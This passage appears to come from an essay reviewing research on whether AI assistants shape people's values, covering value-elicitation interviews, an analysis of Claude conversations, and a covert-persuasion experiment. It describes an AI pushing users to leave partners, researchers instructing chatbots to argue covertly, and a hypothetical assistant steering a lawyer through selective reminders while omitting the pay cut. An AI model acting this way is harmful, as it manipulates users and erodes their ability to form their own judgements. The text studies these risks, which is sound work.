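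This is better evidence than agreement with a flattering summary, because people were judging actual posts. It does not show whether the interview uncovered a taste or formed one. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) report a similar result in *DimSteer*, where 16 writers used program-generated sliders to adjust the style of AI-written drafts. The writers found the sliders useful, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. Something people recognise only when they see it might be an old preference they had never put into words, or a new one.

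Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, draw on Taylor to define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is only a practical matter, but whether it allows an intimate conversation may reflect a value. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to in their own choices. By the end, 97% of participants had a short written description of a value.

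The researchers then linked the values in a "moral graph". One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what was important about the second. For instance, participants thought it wiser to help people articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. This resembles Taylor's claim that one articulation can be truer than another to a sense of what matters. The graph also allows for error without requiring a complete set of values in advance.

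Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and many said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them. However, the links came from stories that GPT-4 wrote about people moving from one value to another, and the researchers had instructed it to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other participants equally convincing stories in which someone moves the opposite way. A majority's view of which value is wiser also wouldn't settle how much of her life the lawyer should give to music.

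### Evidence that AI changes people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time of the study. Another AI rated whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

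Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what they valued in a relationship. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations higher than average, so training on ratings could encourage this behaviour.

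The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Some said things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

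Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, and treat regret as a sign that someone has departed from them. Regret is useful evidence, but many of the messages users regretted had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and Bench's proposal about self-discovery suggests that people may be quicker to disown a change when it turns out badly. If the message had won the partner back, the same user might have said Claude had found the right words. A lack of regret is not reassuring either, since most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them.

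Experiments can show more clearly whether an AI caused a change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for eight weeks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of these then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

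| | Average shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. About 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Among those who did, the effect was still small, probably because the chatbot mentioned the subject only briefly. Even so, people in this group were more likely to think the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The researchers measured the 21-point shift right after the open conversation, so it may have faded. In a related test about social media, more than half the initial effect remained three weeks later.

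A view about basic income is not a personal value. Someone could change their mind about the policy while caring just as much about security or independence. Velez and colleagues chose the subject partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and the lawyer's love of the cello would probably be much harder to change. But covert persuasion had little effect partly because basic income seldom came up, whereas the lawyer might discuss her career at length every week. In that respect, her situation is closer to the open conversation.

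Direct evidence about values is scarce. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. People sought advice and shared information differently when the models used information about them, but the researchers note that effects on how people see themselves remain largely unexamined.

### Telling help from manipulation

Suppose two assistants each talk with the lawyer about her career for a year, and in both cases she leaves the firm and is glad she did. The first asks what she would miss about the law, finds out what the orchestra pays, and suggests three months of unpaid leave before she resigns. The second has learned that she rates conversations about music highly. It tells her nothing false, but it reminds her of a wonderful concert whenever she has a bad day at work, and it never mentions the pay cut.

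Her later approval cannot distinguish the assistants, because she is glad in both cases. Asking whether her choice was true to her values works only if she had definite values on this question before the conversations began. Requiring every version of her to approve would probably rule out both assistants, since the version who stayed at the firm might object to either.

Kanwal and Tran's test of factual accuracy does better. The second assistant makes only true statements but leaves her with a less accurate picture of a musician's life. Their test of open options also favours the first assistant, because she can return from unpaid leave.

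Another test is whether she would still accept the influence if she knew how it had worked. If she read a year of the second assistant's messages and saw forty reminders of the concert and none about money, she would have good reason to reconsider. But knowing about an influence does not always protect people from it. In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them much more than covert argument did. She should see the messages before she resigns, because after a year with the orchestra she might love the work too much to mind how she came to it.
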